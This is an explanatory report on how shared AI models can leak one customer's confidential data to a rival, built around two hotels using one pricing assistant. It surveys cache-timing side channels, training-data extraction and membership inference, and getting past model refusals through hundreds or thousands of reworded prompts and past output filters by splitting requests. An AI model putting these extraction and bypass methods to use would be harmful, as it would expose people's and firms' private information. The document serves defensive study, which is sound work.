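# Preventing shared AI models from leaking one user's private information to rival users

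## How one user's information can reach a rival through a shared model

Cross-user leakage happens when one user of a shared AI system learns or infers information that another user gave it. It can arise in ordinary commercial use because few firms build their own AI. A small number of companies train large general-purpose models, known as foundation models, and sell access to them. Software vendors build products on these models and sell the products to many customers, some of whom compete with each other. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in a standard for connecting models to outside tools, calls a service "multi-tenant" when one model serves many users or client applications. A tenant is a customer whose data and sessions share the provider's system with those of other customers. A rival is a user who would gain from learning another user's private information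 and can query the same system.

Suppose two hotels in one city, A and B, subscribe to the same AI pricing assistant. Hotel A has given the assistant its negotiated corporate rates, discounts, bookings for the coming months, and plan to cut prices in November. Hotel B can already look up A's public room prices on any booking site, but it wants this private information too.

In a similar case, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation on 24 February 2026 into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through STR, CoStar's hotel data tool. As of June 2026, the CMA's case page, *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026), recorded no finding that anyone had broken the law. According to the travel-industry outlet PhocusWire, hotels must provide past room revenue, profit and loss figures and future bookings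 to get STR's reports. STR said that it aggregates and anonymises the data before sharing it.

The CMA treats information as competitively sensitive when it reduces uncertainty in the market and could influence other businesses' strategy. Leaking such information can hurt A or the guests. If B learns about the November cut, it can undercut A first, which hurts A. If B instead learns that A plans to hold its prices, it may decide that it can safely hold its own, which hurts the guests and gives A no reason to complain.

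### Weights, context, training and runtime

A foundation model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. During training, the developer sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring the errors in its output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce them. Most training happens once, on an enormous collection of data. A shorter round, called fine-tuning, then adapts the model to a task, sometimes with one customer's data.

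At runtime, the finished model answers requests. Its weights stay fixed, but the context, which is the text it processes, changes with each request. The user types only part of the context. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in AI coding tools, describes how the surrounding software assembles it. The software adds relevant files to the user's request. When the material is too long to fit, the software uses retrieval, which searches a larger store and copies the best matches into the context. Some systems also keep a memory of notes and past interactions between sessions.

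A secret in the context is gone when the request ends, unless another component saved it, but a secret in the weights remains for as long as the model is in use. The same weights produce the answers for every tenant, and the vendor cannot restrict access to the secret because it is not stored in a separate file that an access check could guard. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), on its antitrust settlement with the rent-pricing company RealPage, makes a similar distinction by setting one group of limits for runtime and another for model training.

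### The routes between users

A model can memorize a user's text during training and may later reproduce some of it, occasionally word for word, for a stranger who supplies the right prompt. Whether hotel A's text is used for training depends largely on the type of account it went through. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) compared the main providers' terms and found that by September 2025 all of them trained on consumers' conversations unless the consumer opted out, while OpenAI and Anthropic exempted enterprise customers. At OpenAI, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down could add a whole conversation to the training data even after an opt-out. So even if A's business contract is sound, its rate plan may end up in a training set because a manager pasted it into a personal account. The pricing vendor might also deliberately train on its customers' data, since forecasts are usually better when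 they draw on every hotel's bookings instead of a single hotel's.

A shared document store can leak data even if the model was never trained on it. Suppose that the vendor keeps every hotel's documents in one searchable collection. If B asks what corporate discounts are typical near the convention centre and the best match is A's contract, retrieval copies that contract into B's context, even though B did not attack the system. The usual remedy is to label every document with its tenant and filter every search by that label, but the leak appears wherever an engineer left the filter out. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists several related faults: lookup keys that omit the tenant, requests misrouted after a failure, shared memory, and poor separation of sessions. Agents, meaning models that act through software tools, make these faults worse because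 an agent that has picked up A's data by mistake can pass it on in a later step, such as an email.

In other cases, several parties deliberately share one context. Two hotels and a conference organiser might use the same assistant to divide up a large group booking, or A's assistant, with A's lowest acceptable price in its context, might answer messages from B. The model then computes its reply to the rival from input that includes the secret, and often the only barrier is an instruction not to reveal it.

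A shared cache can leak information through response times. A model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce the first word of an answer, so providers keep the intermediate results in a prefix cache and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. This saves time, so if tenants share the cache, B can infer from a quick response that someone else recently sent the same opening text. Sun and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Where the Savings Go*, using a standard serving program under realistic traffic and texts of at least 256 tokens (word fragments). With one probe per text, their rate of correct "yes, cached" verdicts exceeded their rate of false ones by at least 98 percentage points. B has to guess the text and send it before the cache entry expires, which providers say happens after about five minutes to 24 hours.

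Commercial providers generally confine each cache to one organisation or account, but this may not protect the two hotels from each other, because the model provider's customer is their software vendor. Sun and Xiao point out that applications and resellers often serve many end users under a single account, and that the provider's isolation does not separate those users unless the vendor passes the boundaries between them on to the provider.

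The last route is through statistics and recommendations. The vendor may publish the city's average room rate, or it may compute B's suggested price from a demand forecast that includes A's bookings. B receives only a number, but A's data affected it. Unlike in the other routes, this flow of information is part of what customers pay for. Repairing a faulty filter takes nothing away from the product, but removing all information about other hotels from a benchmark report would make it worthless.

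Confidential data put into a shared system leaks only when it reaches another user, and American courts have stressed the difference in cases about hotels. In a suit over Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software, the plaintiffs alleged only that each hotel's recommendations might draw on that hotel's own data. According to the law firm WSGR, the appeals court noted that its analysis might have been different had they alleged that the software pooled or used competitors' information. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). A California court dismissed a similar suit because "confidential information is fed in, but less clearly out, of the algorithms", as quoted in Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025).

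Sun and Xiao define leakage for caches, and their definition also fits the other routes quite well. Suppose user A gives the system a secret in one case and something else in another, with everything else the same. Nothing has leaked to a rival, B, if everything B can observe has the same probability in both cases.

### Exact text, inferred facts and advice

The simplest kind of leak is exact text, such as when B obtains the line of A's contract that states the corporate rate. Text can leak this way through weights, stores or shared contexts. This kind of leak is also the easiest to catch, because a filter can compare outputs with A's inputs.

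Leaks are harder to detect when a rival infers a fact from the model's answers, because no single answer contains it. Cache timing reveals such facts, one yes or no at a time. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found that replies to unrelated tasks can reveal them too. They placed a secret number in the contexts of eight commercial models from early 2026, with an instruction never to reveal it. All 160 direct requests for the number failed. They then gave the models harmless, unrelated tasks and trained a small second model to guess the number from the replies. With the most favourable prompts, it recovered two-digit secrets every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four-digit secrets 82% of the time from Opus.

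They propose that a model told to protect a value systematically avoids it, which leaves a pattern. The attacker must know how many digits the secret has, and the instruction must single out the protected value. Against two of the eight models, the attack did no better than chance on secrets of four or more digits. Still, a confidential room rate is a short number of predictable length, and a filter that searches the replies for it would find nothing.

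Advice can also reflect a rival's data without stating it. If A is nearly full, the assistant may use that fact to recommend that B raise Friday's price to $210, without telling B the reason. B learns no specific fact about A, but sets its price much as it would have if it had seen A's bookings. The US Department of Justice (2026) alleges that this happened with apartments, and that competitors' nonpublic information influenced the rents and price recommendations of Pinnacle, a landlord that used RealPage's software. Checking outputs for confidential text doesn't catch this kind of leak, so someone has to establish what the advice would have been without A's data.

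### What a rival brings

None of this requires hotel B to break into anything. *CachePrune* (2026), a proposal for safer cache sharing, assumes an attacker with an ordinary user's privileges and no direct access to the servers, the weights or the readable contents of the cache. Hotel B fits that description, and it can still do a fair amount with that access.

B can question the model repeatedly and combine the answers. Fairoze and colleagues describe the best way to do this, which is to multiply the probabilities of all the replies under each hypothesis about the secret, then choose the hypothesis with the largest product. Weak hints add up quickly under this rule. If each of twenty independent replies is 1.2 times as likely when A is discounting as when it is not, together they favour discounting by 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1. B can also learn how replies vary with the secret by putting secrets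 of its own choosing into the same commercial model.

The rival user, B, can open several accounts. Query limits normally apply per account, and a safeguard that checks each account separately fails if B spreads its requests across accounts that the provider cannot link.

B also contributes data and knows its own figures. Suppose a report gives $150 as the average rate of three hotels, and B's owner has two of them, at $140 and $150. The three rates must sum to $450, so B can work out that A charges $160.

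And B knows the market. It has A's posted price, it knows roughly how hotels set discounts, and it may be able to narrow A's corporate rate to ten candidates before it sends a single query. Sun and Xiao prove a bound that separates this knowledge from the leak itself. Let *m* be the probability that B's best guess is right beforehand, and let *T* be the most by which B's observations can differ in probability between any two candidates, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (always distinguishable). B's chance of naming the secret afterwards is at most

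*m* + (1 − *m*)*T*.

With ten equally likely candidates and *T* = 0.1, B's chance of guessing correctly is at most 19%. If B was already 60% sure of the answer, the limit is 64%, and the system adds at most four of those percentage points. A rival's raw success rate is therefore a poor measure of a safeguard until we subtract the rate the rival could have achieved without the system.

### Record, person or firm

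A privacy safeguard can protect a single record, a person or a whole firm, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. Suppose hotel A contributes 40,000 bookings to a shared model. A guarantee for each record hides any single booking, and a guarantee for each person hides all of one guest's stays, which is the main concern of privacy law. But a rival, hotel B, wants to learn A's discount policy. That policy shows in thousands of bookings, so removing any one booking or guest barely changes what the model reveals about it. Hiding the policy requires a guarantee for the whole firm.

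Rules that count contributors have the same problem, because five hotels may be five contributors or one owner with five buildings. The RealPage settlement sets its runtime limits by owner. Isolation has the problem too, because the provider protects the account as a whole, while the hotels inside it needed protection from each other.

### Four defences and the routes they act on

A minimum-contributor rule applies to statistics and recommendations, and blocks any figure based on fewer than a set number of contributors. It is usually paired with a dominance limit, which caps any one contributor's share of the figure. A data-age rule keeps private data out of statistics and weights until a set time has passed and the data is worth less to a rival. Differential privacy also applies to statistics and weights, and adds random noise so that one unit's data can change the probability of any output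 only within a mathematical bound. Tenant isolation applies to stores, memories and caches, and to weights where the vendor trains a separate add-on for each customer, but it does little to protect parties who chose to put their data into one context.

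## What can be extracted from a model's weights

If hotel A's rate plan gets into a training set, hotel B can read it only if training stores the plan in the weights (memorization) and B finds an input that makes the model reproduce it (extraction). *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal article, points out that memorized text stays in the weights whether or not anyone extracts it. It cites earlier estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. The range is wide partly because models and datasets differ, and partly because researchers have counted memorization in different ways.

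### Why training stores some text and not the rest

Training reduces a language model's errors by raising the probability it gives to the token that came next. Most tokens are predictable from grammar or from thousands of similar passages, and the adjustments for those tokens add up to general skill. But nothing else in the data helps to predict that A charges one corporate client $163, so training can reduce the model's error on that token only by associating the number with the words around it.

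A model can leak private information that appears in only one sentence of its training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added a sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news. They then trained a model on this text, using about 600,000 weights, which is too few to hold all of it. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the model completed the number.

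In the experiments, the model began memorizing a planted number during its first pass through the training data, and memorization peaked when the model predicted unseen text best. Stopping training early enough to prevent memorization would therefore have produced a worse model. These results contradicted what many people had assumed, that memorization was a symptom of overfitting, in which a model trained for too long gets better on its training data but worse on everything else. Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, did not stop the memorization either.

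Text is easier to extract when it is repeated in the training data and when the model is larger. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tested both effects in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Its training data included a web page that listed many links to Reddit discussions, some of them hundreds of times and others only a few. Given the beginning shared by these links and 10,000 attempts, the largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every link they checked that appeared at least 33 times, and none that appeared 17 times or fewer. A version about a quarter of the size reproduced half of the frequent links, and the smallest version reproduced none.

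This is a problem for businesses. A guest's phone number may appear in one booking, but A's corporate rate for a client appears in every confirmation, invoice and reminder A sends them. All the copies of a Reddit link were on a single page, so one long document that repeats a line may be enough to make that line extractable.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset increases the risk. A's rate might be one line among trillions of tokens in a foundation model's original training data, but one line among a few thousand in a software vendor's fine-tuning set, which the vendor may run through several times. The vendor can partly control how much the model memorizes. Carlini and colleagues compared two sets of training settings that gave a model nearly the same accuracy. A planted phrase became extractable after nine appearances under one set, but the model memorized far less under the other.

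### How researchers measure memorization

The planted phrases in these experiments are canaries, made-up secrets whose only purpose is to show whether they can be recovered later. Suppose the canary is a corporate rate, and it could have been any of 128 whole-dollar amounts. After training, the tester writes the same sentence with each of the 128 amounts, has the model compute the probability of each version, and sorts them. The score, which Carlini and colleagues named exposure, depends on the true amount's position in this list:

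exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the secret).

If the true rate ranks fourth, its exposure is log₂(128) − log₂(4) = 7 − 2 = 5. Finding it would take four guesses working down the model's list, compared with an average of about 64 guessing blindly. A secret that ranks first has the maximum exposure here, 7. A secret that left no trace in the model during training would typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1.

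The maximum exposure grows with the number of candidates, so an exposure of 7 would be the highest possible for our hotel rate but low for a credit card number. In one test with a nine-digit canary, the true number ranked first among a billion candidates and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up. A casual user would probably still have missed it, because the canary began with 2, while the most probable first digit after the opening words was 0. Accepting the model's top suggestion at each step would therefore have produced a different number. A search that followed the most promising partial numbers first found the canary after about 100,000 queries.

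Exposure can detect a trace of a secret long before the model produces the secret outright. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies this measure to fine-tuning by planting codes in the training samples. Comparing the true code's probability with that of other codes can show that training made the true code slightly more likely, even when the model never generates it.

Other researchers measure whether the text actually comes out. In the usual test, they give the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage, let it continue by always taking the most probable next token, and check whether the next 50 tokens match. But commercial models usually pick tokens with some randomness, and users can ask more than once. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore asked how likely a text is to appear over many tries.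 If a text has probability p of appearing in one try, then the chance that it appears at least once in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a text has a 0.1% chance of appearing on each attempt, the chance that it never appears in 1,000 attempts is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore about 63%, rising to about 95% with 3,000 attempts. A rival who keeps trying is thus quite likely to obtain text that a tester would see, on average, once in a thousand attempts.

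Many random tries can extract far more than the usual test. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose internal mail a US regulator published. The emails were in the training data of Pythia, a family of open models. In the usual test, the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights reproduced 1.3% of the passages, and the one with 12 billion reproduced 3.07%. With enough random tries, the figures rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. These are upper limits, and a rival with a limited number of queries would get less. For the smaller model, half a million tries per passage recovered 4.4% of the passages with 90% confidence.

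### When a match proves nothing

A model can also produce a training passage it hasn't memorized if the passage is easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They gave an open model, OLMo 2 32B, the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 similar passages written after its training ended. When they asked for the next ten tokens, the model matched 7.54% of the training passages, with a false-positive rate, set from the new passages, of 1.84%. Chance could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one match among the new passages was actually older text.

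They conclude that anyone who claims extraction should run the same test on comparable text from outside the training data. Hayes and colleagues used spam emails for this purpose, which were not a close match for Enron's business mail, but the gap they found was large. After half a million tries, their model had produced only 0.3% of the unseen emails.

This matters for our hotels because a room rate is much shorter than ten tokens. If B asks what a large employer pays at A and the model outputs $165, that may be right only because it is a sensible guess for a hotel of that class.

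Cooper and colleagues also show that text a model has truly memorized may be impractical to extract. By their test, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but someone with 100,000 tries per passage could extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. Some memorized passages were so improbable that producing them at a thousand queries a second would take longer than the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues suggest calling text extractable only if the model memorized it and someone could get it out with a realistic number of queries.

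That argument applies only to a rival who has to wait for the text to appear. Some services also report the probability of each token, and a rival could use these probabilities to rank 128 versions of a sentence, as in the exposure test, even if all 128 are too improbable to ever appear. Whether a provider shows token probabilities may therefore matter as much as how many queries it allows.

### Attacks on models trained on public text

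Carlini and colleagues gave the first large demonstration of extraction, using GPT-2. They generated hundreds of thousands of passages and kept those that seemed likely to be memorized, such as ones to which GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability than a smaller model did. They sent 1,800 candidates to OpenAI, which checked them against the training data and found that 604 were memorized. Of these, 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. The researchers had not been looking for anyone in particular and did not know the training data.

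By 2023, most people used models that had been further trained to act as polite assistants, and these seemed to leak far less. But in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that a certain kind of repetitive request could make ChatGPT drop its assistant style and produce raw web text. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages, which they confirmed by searching nine terabytes of public web data. Of the outputs they examined for personal information, 16.9% contained memorized personal details. The attack worked only on that model, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

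*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on four commercial models, run in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening of a well-known book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more. The best runs recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The Claude run cost about $120. But most runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and runs on a novel published after the models were trained recovered nothing. Famous books are also close to the worst case, because the web contains many copies and quotations of them.

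A real attacker can combine results from several models and prompts. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) did this with several weaker attacks on Pythia. The researchers took 2,000 pieces of personal information from its training data, gave the model the text just before each one, and counted a success if the item appeared in the next 100 tokens. The best single model recovered 22.16% of them. Pooling the answers from models of different sizes raised this to 30.97%, and pooling several checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different stages of training, raised it to 33.07%. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since the test had no comparison with unseen data. The gain from pooling is still a concern because each checkpoint retains slightly different details. If a vendor updates its pricing model every month, B can save the answers from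 each version and pool them.

Another way to vary the prompt is to translate it. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) collected English web passages that each led up to a Twitter handle, an email address or a phone number. Seven open models completed between 3.6% and 16.5% of the items, depending on the model and the type of data. They then translated the passages into French, Italian, Spanish and German, and repeated the test. A search for 600 of the translations found none online, so the models had probably never processed them.

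| Leaks with translated prompts, as a share of leaks in English | Twitter handles | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual models (Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5) | 61–91% | 43–69% | 4–29% |
| Mainly English models (GPT-Neo, GPT-J) | 23–45% | 12–17% | 0.4–4% |

Models that work well in other languages also leak more in those languages. Online handles may transfer best across languages partly because they often resemble the owner's name, which the prompt may contain, while a name gives no clue to a phone number. A provider that tests only in English would miss some of these leaks.

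The most useful result for a defender came from changing the passages' wording, not just their language. When the researchers paraphrased the English passages, the models leaked only a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses. When they paraphrased the passages into another language, the models leaked about a tenth as many. An attacker therefore needs something close to the original text, in whatever language, and most of the tests above supplied it.

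### Testing whether someone's data was used

Membership inference has a more modest goal than extraction. The attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The simplest test is whether the model gives the record an unusually high probability, but the attacker has to decide what probability would be usual for that record.

Researchers disagree about how well tests can tell whether a text was in a language model's training data. When Carlini and colleagues ranked GPT-2's outputs by probability alone, only 9 of 100 top candidates from their basic sampling method were memorized. When they also compared each text with how well an ordinary file compressor could shrink it, 59 were. Nasr and colleagues later found that the same comparison worked well on ChatGPT's outputs. But according to More and colleagues, Maini and others argued in 2024 that such membership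 tests do no better than guessing on language models. They attributed earlier successes to badly matched data. If the training records and the comparison records differ in subject or date, a test can score well by detecting that difference.

The two sides mostly measure different things. On average, GPT-2 gave its training passages about the same probability as new ones, so a test on randomly chosen records has almost nothing to detect. The successful attacks looked for the small number of passages that stand out sharply. A weak average result therefore does not show that a model is safe, because A's rate plan could be one of those exceptions.

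An attacker could run a stronger test by training a set of comparison models, some with the record and some without it, and checking which group the target model resembles. This removes much of the guesswork about how a model usually behaves with or without the record. Few attackers could afford to do this for a large foundation model, but it is much more feasible for a small fine-tuned one.

User inference is an attempt to determine whether a model's training data included anything from a particular person or firm. It can succeed where tests on single records fail, because weak evidence from many documents adds up, just as weak hints from many replies do. Documents from one hotel overlap a lot, so their evidence adds up more slowly than evidence from independent documents would. In tests by More and colleagues, a similar method that pools evidence over a whole dataset reached the same confidence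 with less data when they added shorter and longer versions of each prompt. Pooling over checkpoints did not help, although it had helped a lot with extraction.

Learning that A's data was in the training set would not tell B much, since B may already know that A uses the same vendor. But B can use a membership test to extract a rate from A's data, by writing the same sentence with every plausible rate and testing which version was in the training set. This is the exposure test again, and it avoids the objection about badly matched data because the versions differ only in the rate.

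### From public web text to customers' secrets

Most of these results come from public text because researchers can check and publish it without harming anyone. Two older experiments by Carlini and colleagues used private email, with very different results.

One study tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests the next words as people write email and was trained on the mail of millions of users. The researchers planted random phrases among about a billion training sequences. Phrases that appeared once were not measurably memorized. A phrase that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, meaning it was around a thousand times as probable as a random alternative, which is still far too low for extraction.

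In the other experiment, the researchers trained a separate small model on each of several Enron employees' emails, between 1.7 and 5.6 megabytes per person. The emails contained ten real secrets. Within hours, the researchers extracted three of them, two credit card numbers and a social security number. However, they ran the models on their own machines, with no limit on queries.

Hotel A's risk depends on which of these cases its vendor resembles. If a manager pastes the rate plan into a consumer chatbot once, and the provider later trains on it along with trillions of other tokens, the case looks like Smart Compose, and B will probably get nothing. A vendor that fine-tunes a pricing assistant on its customers' documents is closer to the Enron case. Suppose it has 200 hotels with 500 documents each, and A's rate for one client appears in 50 of them. That is one document in 2,000, compared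 with one sequence in 100,000 for the most frequent Smart Compose phrase. The models are too different to convert these shares into a probability of extraction, but I would not expect the reassuring Smart Compose result to hold for the vendor's model.

Many vendors fine-tune a model that anyone can use, so B can also give the same prompt to the original and to the vendor's version, and attribute the differences to the vendor's data. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) develops an attack based on this comparison and reports that it consistently recovered more fine-tuning data than earlier methods. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) studies a case even closer to the two hotels, in which several clients jointly fine-tune one model and an attacker with only a limited view of the process tries to extract the personal data of others.

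A vendor can run such tests on its own system before release. It controls the fine-tuning data, so it can vary how often each secret appears, which outsiders cannot do for a commercial foundation model. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) repeats phone numbers from the Enron emails a set number of times in the data for two small open models.

Unlike a researcher, B doesn't have A's documents, so it usually lacks the exact wording that the attacks rely on, and it has no copy of the training data to check its results against. But two hotels with the same software probably use the same forms and contract templates, which would give B much of the wording. B can also check a guess by offering A's client a slightly lower price and seeing whether the client switches.

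The secret is also very short. B needs only one number to learn the rate, and can rule out most candidates beforehand, whereas extracting a page of A's contract requires the model to get hundreds of tokens right in a row. An exposure of 3 would be negligible for a credit card number, but it would let B narrow a list of 16 plausible rates to the top two.

These measurements don't cover A's discount policy if the policy exists only as a pattern across bookings. A fine-tuned model can learn that pattern as part of its intended task, then use it to answer B's questions about how a hotel like A prices rooms on a slow Tuesday. A test that looks for copied strings would not detect this leak.

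### Refusals, filters and deduplication

Training a model to refuse requests for private or copyrighted text changes what it tends to say but mostly leaves the stored text in place. Nasr and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 1,000 passages it had already leaked. When given the beginning of each passage in an ordinary prompt, ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them, while a related OpenAI model with less training as a chat assistant completed 75%. Testing only the chat version this way would have suggested that it had memorized very little.

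Refusals make extraction harder, though how much harder varies between products. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the *Harry Potter* book without refusing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first but complied after 258 randomly altered versions of the request. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 versions, then stopped permanently at the end of the first chapter. However, a rival looking for a single number would need much less text than a chapter.

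An output filter works outside the model and blocks replies that match protected text. It can be quite effective against long exact copies if the operator has the protected text. Ahmed and colleagues got past the commercial filters they encountered by adjusting how much text they requested at a time. Small changes in wording can also defeat an exact match. Filtering hardly works for short secrets. The vendor could block every reply that contains $163, but that would also block the price for every other hotel, and B might notice which number never comes up.

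Limiting the number of queries helps because the chance of extracting a passage at least once, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, grows with the number of queries n. For the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, Hayes and colleagues found that almost no passage was nearly certain to appear within ten tries. But commercial limits are much looser. According to More and colleagues, OpenAI's cheapest paid tier in September 2024 allowed 500 GPT-4 queries a minute, or 720,000 a day, and B can open more accounts.

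Deduplication removes repeated text before training. Repetition drives memorization, but the evidence that deduplication reduces leakage is mixed. More and colleagues found that Pythia models trained on deduplicated data leaked less, though combining attacks still recovered much more than any single attack did. Nasr and colleagues found slightly more leakage from the deduplicated versions. In the larger pair of models, 0.596% of the deduplicated version's output was memorized text, compared with 0.548% for the ordinary version. More and colleagues prompted the models with the beginnings of particular training passages, while Nasr and colleagues used random snippets from Wikipedia and counted any memorized text in the output. Deduplication may protect a given passage fairly well and still leave many others that the model can repeat.

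Deduplication also tends to miss information that is repeated within one document or across different ones. GPT-2's developers had removed duplicate documents, but this left in place the links that one page repeated dozens of times. A's corporate rate would also survive, because each invoice and email that mentions it is a different document.

Vendors can delete sensitive details from the data instead, and they should, but they will miss some. Carlini and colleagues tried to find secrets automatically by training two models on separate halves of the data and removing the sentences on which the models disagreed. This missed some secrets, and it fails if the same secret appears in both halves. Of the defences they tried, only differentially private training reliably kept the canary from being extracted. For ordinary training, Carlini and colleagues suggested in the GPT-2 study that developers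 limit how much any single source can contribute to the data.

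## Minimum numbers of contributors and limits on any one contributor's share

Long before language models, statistical offices and antitrust authorities began capping how much a single source can contribute to a published average. They usually combine this cap, called a dominance limit, with a minimum number of contributors. The minimum has to be at least three, because if there are only two contributors, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's exactly. The cap is also needed because an average of ten hotels is practically one hotel's price if that hotel supplies 95% of the room nights.

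Suppose the pricing vendor wants to publish the average corporate rate for downtown hotels. Its software groups the bookings by owner, so that a company with five hotels counts once, then counts the owners and calculates each one's share of the room nights. If there are too few owners, or one has too large a share, the software either withholds the average or merges downtown with a neighbouring district and tests again. It also has to check that nobody can work out a withheld figure from the published ones. If the vendor publishes total revenue for the city and for every district but one, anyone can find the missing total by subtraction, so the vendor must withhold a second district's total too.

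Withholding a figure can itself reveal information. If the downtown average disappears in a month when no hotel closed or left the service, hotel B may infer that one owner's share has just passed the limit.

### Five contributors, none above 25%

The best-known version of these rules came from American health care. In 1996, the *Statement of Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy* described an antitrust "safety zone" for written surveys of prices and wages. The agencies promised not to challenge a survey inside the zone, absent extraordinary circumstances. A third party had to manage the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each statistic had to include data from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than 25% of its weight. The data also had to be aggregated enough that no recipient could identify what a particular provider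 charged or paid. A survey can meet the five-provider minimum and the 25% limit and still fail this last condition.

Firms far outside health care designed their surveys around these numbers. The Justice Department withdrew its support for the policy statements in February 2023, calling them "overly permissive" on information sharing.

The Justice Department argued that the industry had changed too much for guidance from 1993. According to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Antitrust Division Withdraws Three Health Care Policy Statements* (2023), department official Doha Mekki said keeping the zone was like applying audio cassette specifications to digital streaming. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed in July. Hogan Lovells' *FTC joins DOJ in rescinding health care antitrust policies* (2023) criticized the commission for calling the statements outdated without explaining what was outdated about them.

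In December 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department asked the public what new guidance should cover, listing algorithmic pricing and data sharing among the examples. In July 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) still described the agencies as updating the guidelines. Meanwhile, officials have given general advice. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that Daniel Glad of the Justice Department told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go.

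### What a contributor can work out by subtraction

The best-placed attacker is usually another contributor, because it knows part of the answer already. Suppose A sells 70% of the room nights behind an average, B sells 20% and a third hotel, C, sells 10%. A and C charge $200 and B charges $150, so the weighted average is $190. B subtracts its own part, 0.2 × $150 = $30, which leaves $160 for A and C together. B doesn't know C's rate and guesses $220, which is 10% too high. Its estimate of A's rate is then

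(160 − 0.1 × 220) / 0.7 = $197.14.

That is only 1.4% below the true rate. C is so small that a bad guess about it hardly matters.

Now suppose there are five hotels of equal size. B charges $150 and the other four charge $200, so the average is again $190. The five rates add up to $950, and B subtracts its own to get $800 for the others. If B guesses $220 for each of C, D and E, it concludes that A charges $140, which is 30% too low. B will not always do this badly, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If it guesses $220 for two of them and $180 for the third, its estimate for A is $180. If the three errors are independent and typically about 10%, the typical error in B's estimate of A's rate is 10% × √3, or about 17%.

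This is worse than the 10% error B would probably have made by guessing A's rate directly. But if B combines that guess with the estimate from the average in the best way, its typical error falls from 10% to about 8.7%. In the three-hotel case, the same average cuts the error from 10% to about 1.4%.

The shares of A and B explain most of the difference. Call them *a* and *b*. If all the hotels charge similar rates, and B is wrong by a proportion *e* in the same direction about every hotel except A, its error about A is

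*e* × (1 − *a* − *b*) / *a*.

A dominance limit caps *a*, but B's own share also affects how closely B can estimate A's figure. Suppose that, of five hotels, A has 50% of the room nights, B has 44%, and three small hotels have 2% each. If B subtracts its own figure from the total and estimates the small hotels' figures to within 10%, its estimate for A will be off by at most 1.2%. Some statistical offices therefore use the p-percent rule, under which they subtract the two largest contributions from a total and withhold the total if the remainder is less than a set percentage of the largest contribution.

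All of this assumes that B knows who contributed and roughly how large each contributor is. This is quite realistic for hotels, which can count each other's rooms.

### The Agri Stats case

Agri Stats collected data from competing American meat processors and sold it back to them as reports. According to the government's complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register (2026), Agri Stats downloaded the data directly from the processors' ledgers, audited it and converted it to common categories. To receive reports, a processor had to supply complete data for all its facilities. The government called the reports "loosely anonymized", and Agri Stats told processors which companies and facilities took part.

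The weekly sales reports compared a processor's price for each product with the national average and with the average among the most expensive quarter of sellers, and gave the processor's rank, such as fifth out of six. The US Department of Justice found product categories with as few as two processors, where either could find the other's average price by subtraction.

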